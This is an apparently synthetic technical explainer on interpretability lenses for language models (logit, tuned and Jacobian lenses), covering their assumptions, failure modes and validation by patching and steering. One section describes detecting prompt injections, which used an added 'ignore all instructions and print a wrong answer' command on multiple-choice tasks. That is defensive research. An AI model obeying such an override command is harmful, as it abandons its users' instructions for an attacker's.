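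Many larger models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, have separate input and output embedding matrices. In the version of OLMo-1B with separate matrices, a token's input and output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.012 before any alignment, so they were almost unrelated. There is no reason to expect the lens to decode such a model's embeddings back into the input tokens. The jump nostalgebraist saw therefore starts at the input tokens because of GPT-2's design, and the same plot for a current model could look quite different.

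There is also evidence that GPT-2 keeps the identity of its input tokens in another form. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, uses the term "effective embedding" for what the model relies on to identify tokens after the first layer. It defines this as the output of the first feed-forward network when the input is the raw embedding. If that is right, "plasma" can remain available for copying long after the state has stopped resembling that token's row in W_U.

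### What the lens leaves out

nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method extracts some of the information in a state and leaves the rest. The toy model can show how this happens. Give each state a third coordinate, and set that coordinate to zero in every row of W_U. Without normalisation, its value would have no effect on the readout. A later layer could still use it to decide whether to raise "mat" or "dog".

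The post leaves open whether GPT-2 has spare room of this kind. One commenter suggested training a linear model to recover the input token from each layer, which would show whether the information sits in directions that the output step mostly ignores. nostalgebraist doubted that such directions exist, since GPT-2 has to fit about 50,000 tokens into 1,600 coordinates and can't waste any. Instead, the middle layers might temporarily use the directions of tokens that are nearly impossible in the context, then clear them before the end. If so, a word like "Garland" in an early cell could be a side effect of some other computation, unrelated to the prediction. The thread contains no test of either idea.

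*Copy Suppression* describes an attention head that responds to intermediate predictions. When earlier layers favour a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. This is good evidence that intermediate predictions play a part in the model's own computation and aren't just an artefact of the lens.

But when the researchers recalculated the head's attention to each word using only the part of the state along that word's row in W_U, they recovered just 25% of the head's effect on the output. Adding the rows of similar words, along with a learned scale and offset for each token, raised this to 61%. Even a head that deals with predictions seems to use more than the single direction the lens would use for a word.

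Barez and colleagues warn that the model may not use the information that a readout recovers from its state. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the state and see what happens to the output. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer built around this idea. It shows a grid of layers and positions, decodes each cell with either the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, and lets the user edit the cell to follow up a reading with an experiment.

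Despite these limits, researchers still use the plain logit lens on large models, and for some purposes its lack of training is an advantage. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies how DeepSeek V3 adds two recalled numbers while processing filler tokens, such as a row of dots, that carry no information about the problem. At the filler positions, the logit lens recovers both numbers and their sum between layers 30 and 60. A tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final output, so it would be biased towards the sum and away from the two numbers.

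*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* adds a check that helps when the possible answers are known in advance. The paper's prompts describe a family and stop where a word such as "daughter" or "uncle" should follow. Before interpreting which word ranks first, the researchers add up the probability that the readout gives to all 14 possible family words. If the total is close to zero, their ranking at that layer means very little.

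## What the readout assumes and where it fails

The logit lens decodes every state with the model's final normalisation and unembedding. Treating the result as the model's prediction at that layer requires four assumptions, each of which holds some of the time: that all layers use the same coordinates, that the final normalisation suits early states, that each state is a provisional guess at the next token, and that the model uses whatever the lens decodes.

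### Shared coordinates

In the toy model, the state before the last layer is (0.2, 1.0), and the lens ranks "dog" first. Rotating the state a quarter turn anticlockwise gives (−1.0, 0.2). The logits become −1.0 for "mat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.8 for "the", so "the" comes first with a probability of 0.58. The rotation loses no information, but someone scanning a grid would probably take "the" for a safe early guess and not suspect that the decoder no longer fits the state.

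Some real models have a problem like this. Belrose and colleagues gave the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B part of the abstract of the original transformer paper. The logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in an extended version that passes each state through the model's last layer before decoding. A trained decoder produced plausible words from the earlier layers, so their states contained information about the next token.

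The lens fails in another way on the multilingual model BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token is often the input token. In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token almost disappears from the readout after one layer. A cell in the middle of the grid may therefore show a prediction of the next token in one model and the current token in another.

Belrose and colleagues also measured how the states change across the layers of Pythia-12B. For each layer they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less their matrices resembled each other. The matrices often changed sharply at the final layer, but the lens treats every earlier layer as if its states were in the final layer's format.

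Newer models have the same problem. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained decoders for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32-billion-parameter models they plot, the trained decoder ranked the model's final choice first at about 20% of positions after one layer. The logit lens rarely ranked it first until the last phase of the network, which on average is about the last fifth of the layers.

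The 20% figure shows that the logit lens misses information in early states, but it doesn't show that the model has worked out much of its answer by then. Gupta and colleagues found that "the" makes up 4% to 5% of ordinary text, so always guessing "the" would be right that often, and a decoder that knows the current token can do much better.

*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) reports a more complete failure in three of eight "omnimodal" models, which handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. The lens gave the correct answer almost no support at any layer, but trained linear classifiers detected the misleading signal in the test items with 83% to 99% accuracy. The lens can therefore miss the answer even when the state contains relevant information. The gap between the two results doesn't measure the lens's error, because the lens and the classifiers had different targets.

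Neighbouring layers seem to use similar coordinates, as we would expect from residual connections and weight decay. Belrose and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Removing any other layer barely raised the loss. If each layer needed its input in a format that only the previous layer could supply, every removal should have ruined the output. Small changes in coordinates from one layer to the next can still add up over thirty layers, which would explain why the lens often works in later layers and fails in earlier ones.

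A sensible readout is therefore better evidence than a senseless one. With GPT-2, the lens completed "an aut" as "autoreceptor", which a mismatched decoder is unlikely to do by accident. But nonsense, or a common word such as "the", could mean either that the state holds no prediction or that the lens can't decode it.

### The final normalisation and bias

Training fits the final normalisation only to final states. In models with full layer normalisation, this step includes a learned shift. Multiplying the shift by W_U gives each token's logit its own fixed offset, regardless of the text. If an early state gives all tokens similar logits, these offsets can determine which token ranks highest.

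Normalisation also lets coordinates that W_U ignores affect the readout. Suppose the toy model's final state, (2.0, 1.0), had a third coordinate, and every row of W_U had a zero in that position. If the third coordinate is 0, the probabilities after RMSNorm are 0.67 for "mat", 0.31 for "dog" and 0.01 for "the". If it is 10, they are 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19. The ranking is the same, but the model looks much less certain, because the large coordinate makes the vector longer and normalisation then shrinks the first two coordinates more.

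Some models have neurons in the final layer that lower confidence, and a readout from an earlier layer leaves out their effect. Intermediate states also contain a few coordinates with unusually large variation. In Pythia-12B, two of these coordinates dominate the covariance at layer 4. Their size differs between layers, which can make the readout sharper or flatter for reasons unrelated to the next word.

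#### Systematic bias

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens favours some tokens overall. They averaged its distributions over many positions, did the same for the model's final distributions, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. A lens can be wrong about individual tokens and still score zero if its errors cancel out.

The bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, so tokens drawn from the model's average output receive, as a geometric average, between 1/16 and 1/32 of the probability they should. By the same measure, the final output of Pythia-160M differs by only 0.0068 bits from that of Pythia-12B, which is 75 times its size.

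Belrose and colleagues conclude that the readouts can't represent a rational agent updating its beliefs on new evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because someone could then make money by betting against the agent. If the lens gives a token too low a probability at layer 10 in almost every text, anyone can predict that the probability will rise by the last layer.

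This argument points to a flaw in the decoder more than in the model. If the toy model's last layer added (1.8, 0) after every prefix, the lens would underestimate "mat" every time, even though the model's computation would be sound. Adding the same constant before decoding would correct the readout.

#### Common and rare tokens

Gupta and colleagues found that the plain lens gives frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers, where most of its top-ranked tokens fall outside the 1,000 most common. They suggest that this happens because the less common tokens number in the tens of thousands, so when the lens decodes a state poorly, it will usually rank one of them first. This may be all that explains odd early readouts such as "Garland" in GPT-2.

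Token frequency can also make a poor decoder look good. In Gupta and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the ten most common tokens account for 23% to 25% of the text and the next 90 for another 16% to 20%. A decoder that ignored the text and always ranked the vocabulary by frequency would have the next token in its top 100 about 40% of the time. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports this problem in a decoder whose constant term had a correlation of 0.656 with log token frequency.

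Ranks avoid one problem with normalisation. Dividing a state by its length changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order, so a very large coordinate that has no weight in W_U doesn't change the ranks. Comparing two texts at the same layer helps correct for constant bias, which affects both readouts in much the same way.

#### A suspicious last row

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how often the lens's top token correctly completed short prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". At the last layer of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the lens was right for 0.2% of the geography prompts, while a trained decoder was right for 57.6%. Billa attributes the difference to a mismatch in normalisation.

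But the lens and the model are identical at the last layer, so they should be equally accurate there. More likely, the saved vector had already been through the final normalisation and the lens normalised it again. Billa excludes the last layer when choosing where to intervene, so this probably has little effect on the study's main results.

### The state as a provisional prediction

Even a decoder that fits the state perfectly would return tokens, and we would still have to decide what they mean. On the iterative-refinement view, each layer improves a running guess at the next token. Belrose and colleagues support this view with an argument that Jastrzębski and colleagues made in 2017 for image classifiers. If each layer adds only a little, the loss after the last layer is approximately

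loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_l) + F_(l+1) · g_(l+1) + … + F_L · g_L

where g_j is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, at the point where layer j makes its addition. Training lowers the loss, so it should favour additions that point away from the gradient. Every layer would then make the correct next token a little less surprising.

Belrose and colleagues checked this in Pythia-6.9B on about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine similarity between the addition and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. The similarities were small, never exceeding 0.05 in magnitude, but those between random vectors with the same number of coordinates (more than eight million) rarely exceed 0.0006.

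A cosine of 0.05 means that 0.25% of the squared length of a layer's addition lies along the gradient. Layers tend to improve the prediction, but most of what they add could serve some other purpose.

On the rival view, middle layers mainly hold content other than the next-token prediction, such as facts, partial results and information for later positions. Training encourages this because a state at "Colosseum" can lower the loss at "of", several tokens later. The "France" readout at "Tower" and the numbers at DeepSeek V3's filler tokens fit this view.

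Billa's data show that an answer can become readable late in the model. Billa trained a small neural network for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers to adjust the state before the usual output step. The table gives the first layer at which each method passed a threshold.

| Prompt type | Example | Trained network over 50% correct | Logit lens over 10% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, | layer 1 | layer 19 |
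| Geography | Paris is the capital of | layer 7 | layer 22 |
| Arithmetic | 2 + 5 = | layer 11 | layer 21 |
| Word change | The opposite of hot is | layer 19 | layer 18 |
| Analogy | hot is to cold as big is to | layer 20 | layer 17 |

For sequences, the trained network could read out the answer 18 layers earlier than W_U could. Billa interprets gaps like this as a sign that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly early on and only later aligns it with W_U.

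Another possible explanation is that the readout network computes part of the answer itself, since it learned from correct answers. To continue the list of days, it only has to find "Wednesday" in the state and have learned that "Thursday" comes next. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that when a complex decoder succeeds, the answer may be computable from the state without being encoded there. The early layers in the table may therefore only show when the information needed to compute the answer becomes available.

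The last two rows don't show that the lens is the better decoder for analogies and word changes either. The threshold for the lens was lower, and the network's best score on analogies was only 63%.

Both views can be partly right, since a state is a sum and can hold a rough guess alongside other material. But they interpret the same grid differently. In the five other models in *Senses Wide Shut*, the correct answer is readable in the middle layers but fades before the output, and the readouts alone can't settle why. On the refinement view, these models had the right prediction and later layers made it worse. On the rival view, the middle layers recorded what was in the sound or image, and this never became a prediction.

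The idea that each layer refines a prediction of the next token is most convincing at the last position of a prefix and in the upper layers, where the model has little left to do except produce that token. At earlier positions and lower layers, it is safer to treat a readout as a list of tokens related to the state.

### What can be decoded and what the model uses

Suppose the toy model's third coordinate records whether a sentence is about an animal, and no later layer responds to it. A researcher could train a classifier, usually called a probe, to recover this fact perfectly, but changing the coordinate would have no effect on the predicted next word.

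Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can succeed without revealing anything the model uses. The information it finds may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property being probed, as word frequency does with part of speech. The logit lens isn't trained, so it can't learn such shortcuts, but its readouts are still only correlational evidence about what the model does.

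*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) studies how language models count and shows a gap between what their states contain and what the logit lens reads from them. A linear probe on states averaged over the positions of the counted items explained 99.7% of the variation in the count. From the same averaged states, the logit lens found the right number at most 23.4% of the time. At the last position, where the model has to answer, the lens peaked at 41.6%, and the model's actual output was right only 38.6% of the time. The lens scored low here because the model usually failed to turn the count available in its states into a correct answer.

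#### Patching

Only an intervention can show whether a model uses some information. Activation patching, for example, copies a state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Lincroft and colleagues take the state at "Tower" after layer 20 from their Eiffel Tower prompt and put it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer. The model then predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome", so the copied state was enough to change the answer. If the answer had stayed the same, the relevant information would have been somewhere else or in several places.

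The patch replaces the whole vector, so it doesn't show which part of the state caused the effect. It would have worked just as well if the readout at "Tower" had included neither "France" nor "Paris". To test the readout itself, a researcher needs an experiment whose result depends on what the readout shows.

Gupta and colleagues tested their readouts by inserting states from another task. The readouts, which came from a trained decoder, suggested that a model answering a multiple-choice question first ranks the valid letters highest and then chooses among them. If so, a state inserted before the switch between these stages should do little harm, while one inserted after it should determine the kind of answer the model gives.

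One experiment copied states from a sentiment task, where the answers are "positive" and "negative", into multiple-choice questions. In Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered A, B, C or D when the states were copied into early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied into later ones. The readouts predicted the layer of this change well in three of the four models tested. They failed in Llama-3-8B, where "neutral" ranked high although it wasn't one of the options. This is good evidence that the readouts reflect something about the model's computation, even if they can't always locate the layer where the answer changes.

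#### Steering and the Linear Accessibility Profile

Steering adds a chosen vector to a state to push the output in a particular direction. It works for some concepts and layers and fails for others. Billa tests whether the logit lens can predict where it will work, using a set of measurements called the Linear Accessibility Profile. The main measurement is the lens accuracy used above, the share of prompts for which the top token at a given layer is the right answer.

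Billa built 25 families of prompts, each with a fixed template, two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer. The main comparison uses 24 of them. At each layer, Billa averaged the states from prompts with the first answer, subtracted the average for the second answer, and added the difference to the states from prompts with the second answer. Billa measured success by how much the probability of the first answer rose.

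In all five models tested, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a family's highest lens accuracy predicted its largest steering effect. The rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91, where 1 means that both measures put the families in the same order. The lens also helped find the right layer to steer. When Billa steered Gemma-2-2B towards Paris at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.

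A trained probe was a much worse guide, since its accuracy was above 93% at every layer but steering in the early layers did nothing. The probe could decode information in those layers that steering couldn't use. Billa tried only one way of changing that information, and the model may still use it, because the answer depends on the prompt and everything about the prompt has to pass through the early layers.

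The correlations need some qualification:

- Many families have a lens accuracy near zero and a steering effect near zero, which raises the correlation. Among families with a peak accuracy above 0.1, it falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, although it stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.
- Lens accuracy and steering effects both increase with depth. In a separate comparison across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for layer number.
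- The prediction works for closely matched families. Across more varied prompts, which differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

Two families also had moderate lens accuracy but barely responded to steering. In a test with odd and even numbers, "odd" ranked only 13,440th when the steering vector was decoded. In a test of gender, the vector did point to "she", but the word's probability rose by only 0.012. Billa attributes this small rise to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. That isn't very convincing, since the probability could still have risen by about 0.6.

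A deeper limitation is that the lens and this kind of steering use the same output step. Apart from normalisation, the logits of h + d are the logits of h plus the logits of d. If d decodes to "Paris" and few layers remain, adding it will make "Paris" more likely. The study is therefore good evidence that late readouts of one-word answers correspond to something that affects the output, but much weaker evidence about middle layers, where the model may rely on content that the lens can't decode.

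### Checks before relying on a readout

Most of these problems are easy to test for, and the first few checks need only the saved states:

- Check that the last row of the grid matches the model's real output, apart from rounding.
- Average the readouts at each layer over many texts and compare the result with the average final distribution. If the two are far apart, single cells are unreliable, and it is better to compare texts at the same layer.
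- Count how many different tokens reach first place. In the failed GPT-2 replication, one version of the decoder seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but it had only nine different top tokens across all prompts, and all nine were generic.
- Look for the input token. If it keeps coming first, as in BLOOM, the readouts don't show a developing prediction.
- Compare any rank score with that of a decoder that ignores the text and lists tokens by frequency.
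- When comparing a few possible answers, check their total probability first, as in the test with family words. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, the digits 1 to 9 together received no more than 1.5% at the last position, for counting, arithmetic and random text alike.
- Try a trained decoder before concluding that a state lacks some information, and test that decoder on random labels to see how much it can learn by itself.
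- Before claiming that the model uses what a readout shows, patch or steer the state on many prompts, and repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. If removing the information changes nothing, the model may still have another copy of it.

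## Training a translator for each layer: the tuned lens

The logit lens leaves out what the remaining layers would add. It also assumes that every state is already in the final layer's coordinates, but *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to match W_U. Both errors are partly predictable. If later layers add much the same vector for every text, or change the coordinates in the same way each time, a decoder can learn the correction from examples. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to do this. For each layer, it trains a small map, which they call a translator, between that layer's state and the model's output step.

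### How the method works

For the state after layer l, the readout is

q_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

where A_l is a square matrix and b_l is a vector. The matrix can rotate, stretch or mix the coordinates, and the vector adds a constant. If A_l leaves the state unchanged and b_l is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Training takes five steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights, including W_U, stay as they are.
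2. Give each layer its own A_l and b_l, starting from the logit lens.
3. Run the model on ordinary text, and keep the hidden states and the final distribution p at every position.
4. Decode each state with the formula and compute KL(p‖q_l).
5. Change A_l and b_l slightly to lower the average divergence, then repeat with new text.

In the rotated toy example, the state before the last layer was (−1.0, 0.2) after the quarter turn, and the logit lens ranked "the" first. A suitable A_l turns the state back by sending (x, y) to (y, −x). If the last layer adds (1.8, 0) after every prefix, training will also set b_l to (1.8, 0).

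| Decoder | Vector that W_U receives | Top word | KL divergence from the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−1.0, 0.2) | the (0.58) | 2.02 bits |
| With A_l only | (0.2, 1.0) | dog (0.64) | 0.62 bits |
| With A_l and b_l | (2.0, 1.0) | mat (0.73) | 0 bits |

The matrix undoes the rotation, and the constant b_l makes up for the missing layer. In a real model, the later layers add something different for each text, so b_l can match only the part that is common to all texts.

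The target in step 4 is the model's own final distribution, not the actual next word. Suppose the text continues with "rug", but the model gives "rug" almost no probability. A translator trained on the actual next word would learn to raise the probability of "rug", and over many texts it could pick up regularities of language that the model never uses. Its readouts might then predict the text better than the model does, but be a poor guide to the model's predictions. Training the translator to match the model's output doesn't reward it for correcting the model's mistakes.

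Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 66 million tokens. They took the text from the model's validation data where they could. Training all the translators for a model took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs. Reusing W_U leaves fewer weights to train. In the largest GPT-2, each A_l has 2.56 million entries, but if every layer had its own output matrix, each matrix would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new output matrices needed much more training and often still gave worse predictions.

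### Accuracy, bias and transfer

The tests covered GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. The main measure was perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so an average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every case. In BLOOM-560M, it still did better when both lenses passed the state through the model's last layer before decoding, so keeping that layer does not remove the need for a translator.

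The tuned lens was also much less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens, largely because training can adjust b_l to cancel a constant error. The lower bias makes single cells of the grid easier to interpret, but it isn't independent evidence about what the states contain.

When Belrose and colleagues applied each of Pythia-12B's translators to the other layers, the loss rose only modestly for nearby layers. It rose more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss. This fits the idea that coordinates drift gradually through the network, except for the pair of unusually large coordinates that appears early in the model. Translators trained on layers with this pair did worse on layers without it than the other way round.

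A translator trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned version of that model. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues combined translators trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's own W_U and compared them with translators trained on Vicuna. On general text, the transferred translators increased the divergence from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On chat dialogues, there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning had apparently left the states in much the same format, so a researcher studying a fine-tuned model may not need to train a new lens.

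### Detecting prompt injections

A prompt injection is text meant to make a model abandon its instructions and follow an attacker's. Belrose and colleagues suspected that such text would produce unusual prediction trajectories. They gave Pythia-12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added command to ignore all instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log probability of every answer option at every layer. They fitted two standard outlier detectors only to the trajectories of prompts without the injection.

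The score was the probability that a detector rates a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With tuned-lens trajectories, the better of the two detectors scored 1.00 on five tasks and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four. With logit-lens trajectories, it scored between 0.61 and 1.00 on the first five. The perfect scores came on tasks where the attack greatly reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell from 67.1% to zero on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only from 95.5% to 62.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, where detection was poor.

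The baseline measures how far a middle-layer state lies from the usual states, without decoding anything. It also scored 1.00 on the same five tasks, and the tuned lens clearly beat it on only one of the nine. The attacks all used the same message, changing only the wrong answer, and the test included no odd but harmless prompts, so a detector that reacted to any strange ending could have done just as well.

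### Causal basis extraction

Like any other probe, a translator can achieve low perplexity by using information that only correlates with what the model uses. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions in a state that most affect the lens's predictions and then removes them from the model.

To erase a direction v (a vector of length one), they replace the state's component along v with its average over many texts:

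h' = h + ((h̄ − h) · v) v

where h̄ is the average state. Setting the component to zero would be simpler. But if the component is close to 10 in every text, zero is a value that the later layers have never had to handle, and the damage would be hard to interpret. The influence of v on the lens is the average KL divergence between the readouts before and after the erasure. The rest of the procedure is a search followed by an intervention:

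1. Find the direction with the greatest influence on the lens.
2. Find the most influential direction at right angles to those already found, and repeat.
3. Erase each direction from the model's own states at that layer, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the final output moves.

At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. Some of the correlation is built in, because the lens and the model share W_U, and the residual stream carries a direction forward unless a later layer changes it.

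In a second experiment, on Pythia-160M, they checked whether the lens and the model also respond in the same way when a state is changed. They replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from a different text. They compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's log probabilities, giving more weight to likely tokens. The changes were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

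### Linear shortcuts between layers

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted linear maps between any two layers, not just from each layer to the output. For a starting layer l and a later layer m, they chose the matrix A that minimises the sum of

‖A h_l − h_m‖²

over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each. This is ordinary linear regression, so it needs far less computation than training on KL divergence. There is no constant term.

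Regression minimizes squared error, which treats all coordinates alike, including any that have no effect on the output. The tuned lens minimizes KL divergence, which counts only differences that change the predicted probabilities. If the toy model had a large third coordinate that W_U multiplied by zero, the regression would be fitted to reproduce it, but the tuned lens would not. Neither paper compared the two methods directly.

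In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the shortcut's top token matched the model's at 28% to 45% of positions. Up to layer 44, the shortcut beat the unmapped state by more than 20 percentage points. In BERT, the unmapped states gave almost no correct predictions in the first ten layers. The researchers also checked 50 sentences by hand to see whether the top five words at each BERT layer were grammatically plausible. They judged 85.4% of the shortcut's words plausible, compared with 52.8% for the unmapped states.

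Yom Din and colleagues conclude that early states often approximate the final prediction well. In an experiment with early exit, however, where a program stopped the model once a readout seemed confident enough, the 24-layer GPT-2 could skip only a few layers if it was to agree with the full model 95% of the time. It skipped 3.3 on average with the shortcut and 1.4 without it. GPT-2's maps also lost accuracy when they were fitted to Wikipedia and tested on news text, or the reverse, with an average loss of 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other. BERT's accuracy barely changed.

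They then replaced only one kind of component in the later layers with a linear map. Replacing attention did the least harm, even though it stops positions from exchanging any information. One explanation they offer is that attention has usually gathered most of the context by then. If so, a map that sees only one position can work surprisingly well.

Later work suggests that much smaller maps may be enough. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) passes the state through a bottleneck with 1% of its dimensions. For the largest GPT-2, the bottleneck has 16 dimensions, so the map needs 51,200 weights instead of 2.56 million. Lombardo and colleagues cite a related method, LoRA-Lens, that matched the full tuned lens with 3% to 10% of the dimensions. The part of an early state that helps predict the output therefore seems to occupy a small share of the available directions.

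### Does the translator do some of the model's work?

In the toy table, the full translator ranks "mat" first before the last layer has run, although the model itself ranks it first only because of the last layer. Adding a constant is fairly harmless, since it only supplies what the last layer adds to every text. But the matrix can also reproduce what the last layer adds only to some texts. Suppose each state has a third coordinate that W_U ignores, equal to 1 in sentences about cats and 0 otherwise, and the last layer adds (1.8, 0, 0) only when this coordinate is 1. A translator can learn the same rule by adding 1.8 times the third coordinate to the first. It will then decode "mat" from a state that encodes only that the sentence is about a cat.

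Causal basis extraction wouldn't detect this, because erasing the third coordinate changes the translator's and the model's outputs in the same way.

The embeddings are an extreme case. The model's layers have computed nothing at h_0, but a translator can still learn to map each token's embedding to the words that usually follow it, as the zero-layer transformer that Elhage and colleagues describe does. A sensible readout at h_0 therefore reflects what the translator learned in training.

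Barez and colleagues warn that a map trained to match the final prediction may hide the steps that lead to it. In the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by comparing the tuned lens with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but only fragments below layer 58.

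Across six sets of such prompts, the tuned lens recovered fewer intermediate concepts than either of the other lenses. It recovered almost none on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, as expected of a decoder trained to predict the output. It was the best of the three at predicting the model's output at every depth, and Gurnee and colleagues call it "too good at its job". These results show that a tuned-lens trajectory can skip steps in the model's reasoning, though they aren't evidence that translators decode badly, because translators aren't trained to recover intermediate concepts.

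They also looked at what the translators had learned. In roughly the first third of the layers, A_l was close to the identity, and without b_l the readouts were almost the same as the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input there, since its whole advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant b_l.

This can't be true of every model. After one layer, the translators Lombardo and colleagues trained matched the model's final choice at about 20% of positions, which is probably more than a constant guess could achieve. Across their eight models, the figure rose to 35% over roughly the first fifth of the layers. Lombardo and colleagues take this to mean that the states contain the predictive information from the start, but it isn't aligned with W_U. The rise is better evidence about the states than the starting figure is, because the translators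 have the same form at every layer while the states change. Decoding with b_l removed is an easy way to check whether a lens uses the state at all.

A translator is also limited because it applies one fixed map to one position and can't use information from elsewhere in the text. In the Colosseum example, it can't reliably produce "Rome" at "of" unless attention has already brought some information about the Colosseum to that position. If the translator produces "Rome" at an early layer, that is good evidence that the relevant information has arrived, even if the model hasn't yet turned it into an answer.

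The tuned lens's early readouts can differ from the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts that contained wrongly labelled examples. The tuned lens was most accurate at an early layer, and its accuracy fell to chance by the last one. The translators had been trained on ordinary text, so a readout is best understood as an estimate of the output that a state normally leads to. On these prompts, the later layers produced a different output.

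*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* investigates whether models use more layers to work out longer chains of family relations. The study aims to measure how readable a state already is, so it uses the logit lens rather than a trained translator, which compensates for the layers still to come. If a translator filled in the last steps of a long chain, the answer might seem to appear as early as it does for a short one.

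### Recent comparisons with the logit lens

The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when an open model can be used to explain a closed one, and it uses the logit lens for its layer-by-layer analysis. Repeating that analysis with a tuned lens made no significant difference, though this check used only 100 prompts and a single training run.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) uses both the logit lens and the tuned lens on protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words. The researchers trained translators on a database of protein sequences and used them for all the sequence analyses, but used the logit lens for protein structure and for two models' combined inputs.

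Training has helped very little on images. *LatentLens* (2026) studies language models that receive pictures as a series of visual tokens. The researchers trained translators on about 1.15 million of these tokens for four combinations of language model and image encoder. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and did worse in the other three. This is probably because the model's output at an image position doesn't describe that part of the picture, so a translator trained to match the output learns little about what the state contains.

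## Averaging later layers' effects: the Jacobian lens

A tuned lens learns from examples what the later layers usually produce, so it can show an answer at a depth where the model has not yet computed it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no training. It measures how a small change in a hidden state would change the states at the end of the network and averages that effect over many texts. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

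### What a Jacobian is

The derivative of a function with one input and one output is its slope, the change in the output per unit of change in the input when the change is tiny. A function that turns one vector into another has a slope for every pair of an input coordinate and an output coordinate. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these slopes. Suppose the toy model's last layer turns a state (x, y) into (x + xy, y). Its Jacobian is:

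| | Slope with respect to x | Slope with respect to y |
|---|---|---|
| First output, x + xy | 1 + y | x |
| Second output, y | 0 | 1 |

At the state (0.2, 1.0), the top-left entry is 2, so raising x by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.02. At (0.2, −1.0), the same entry is 0, so the same change has no effect on the first output. The average of the two entries is 1.

### From Jacobians to a lens

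In a transformer, a change to the hidden state at position t can reach the final state at t and, through attention, the final states at all later positions. Each pair of positions has its own Jacobian. The J-lens averages them into one matrix per layer and applies the model's usual output step to the result:

J_l = average of ∂h_(final,t') / ∂h_(l,t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t' ≥ t

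readout = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Fitting the lens takes four steps:

1. Take 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data.
2. Run the model on each sequence and keep the states at every layer.
3. For each coordinate of the final state, run a backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training. One pass covers all the earlier layers at once.
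4. Average the results over positions and then over sequences.

For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts.

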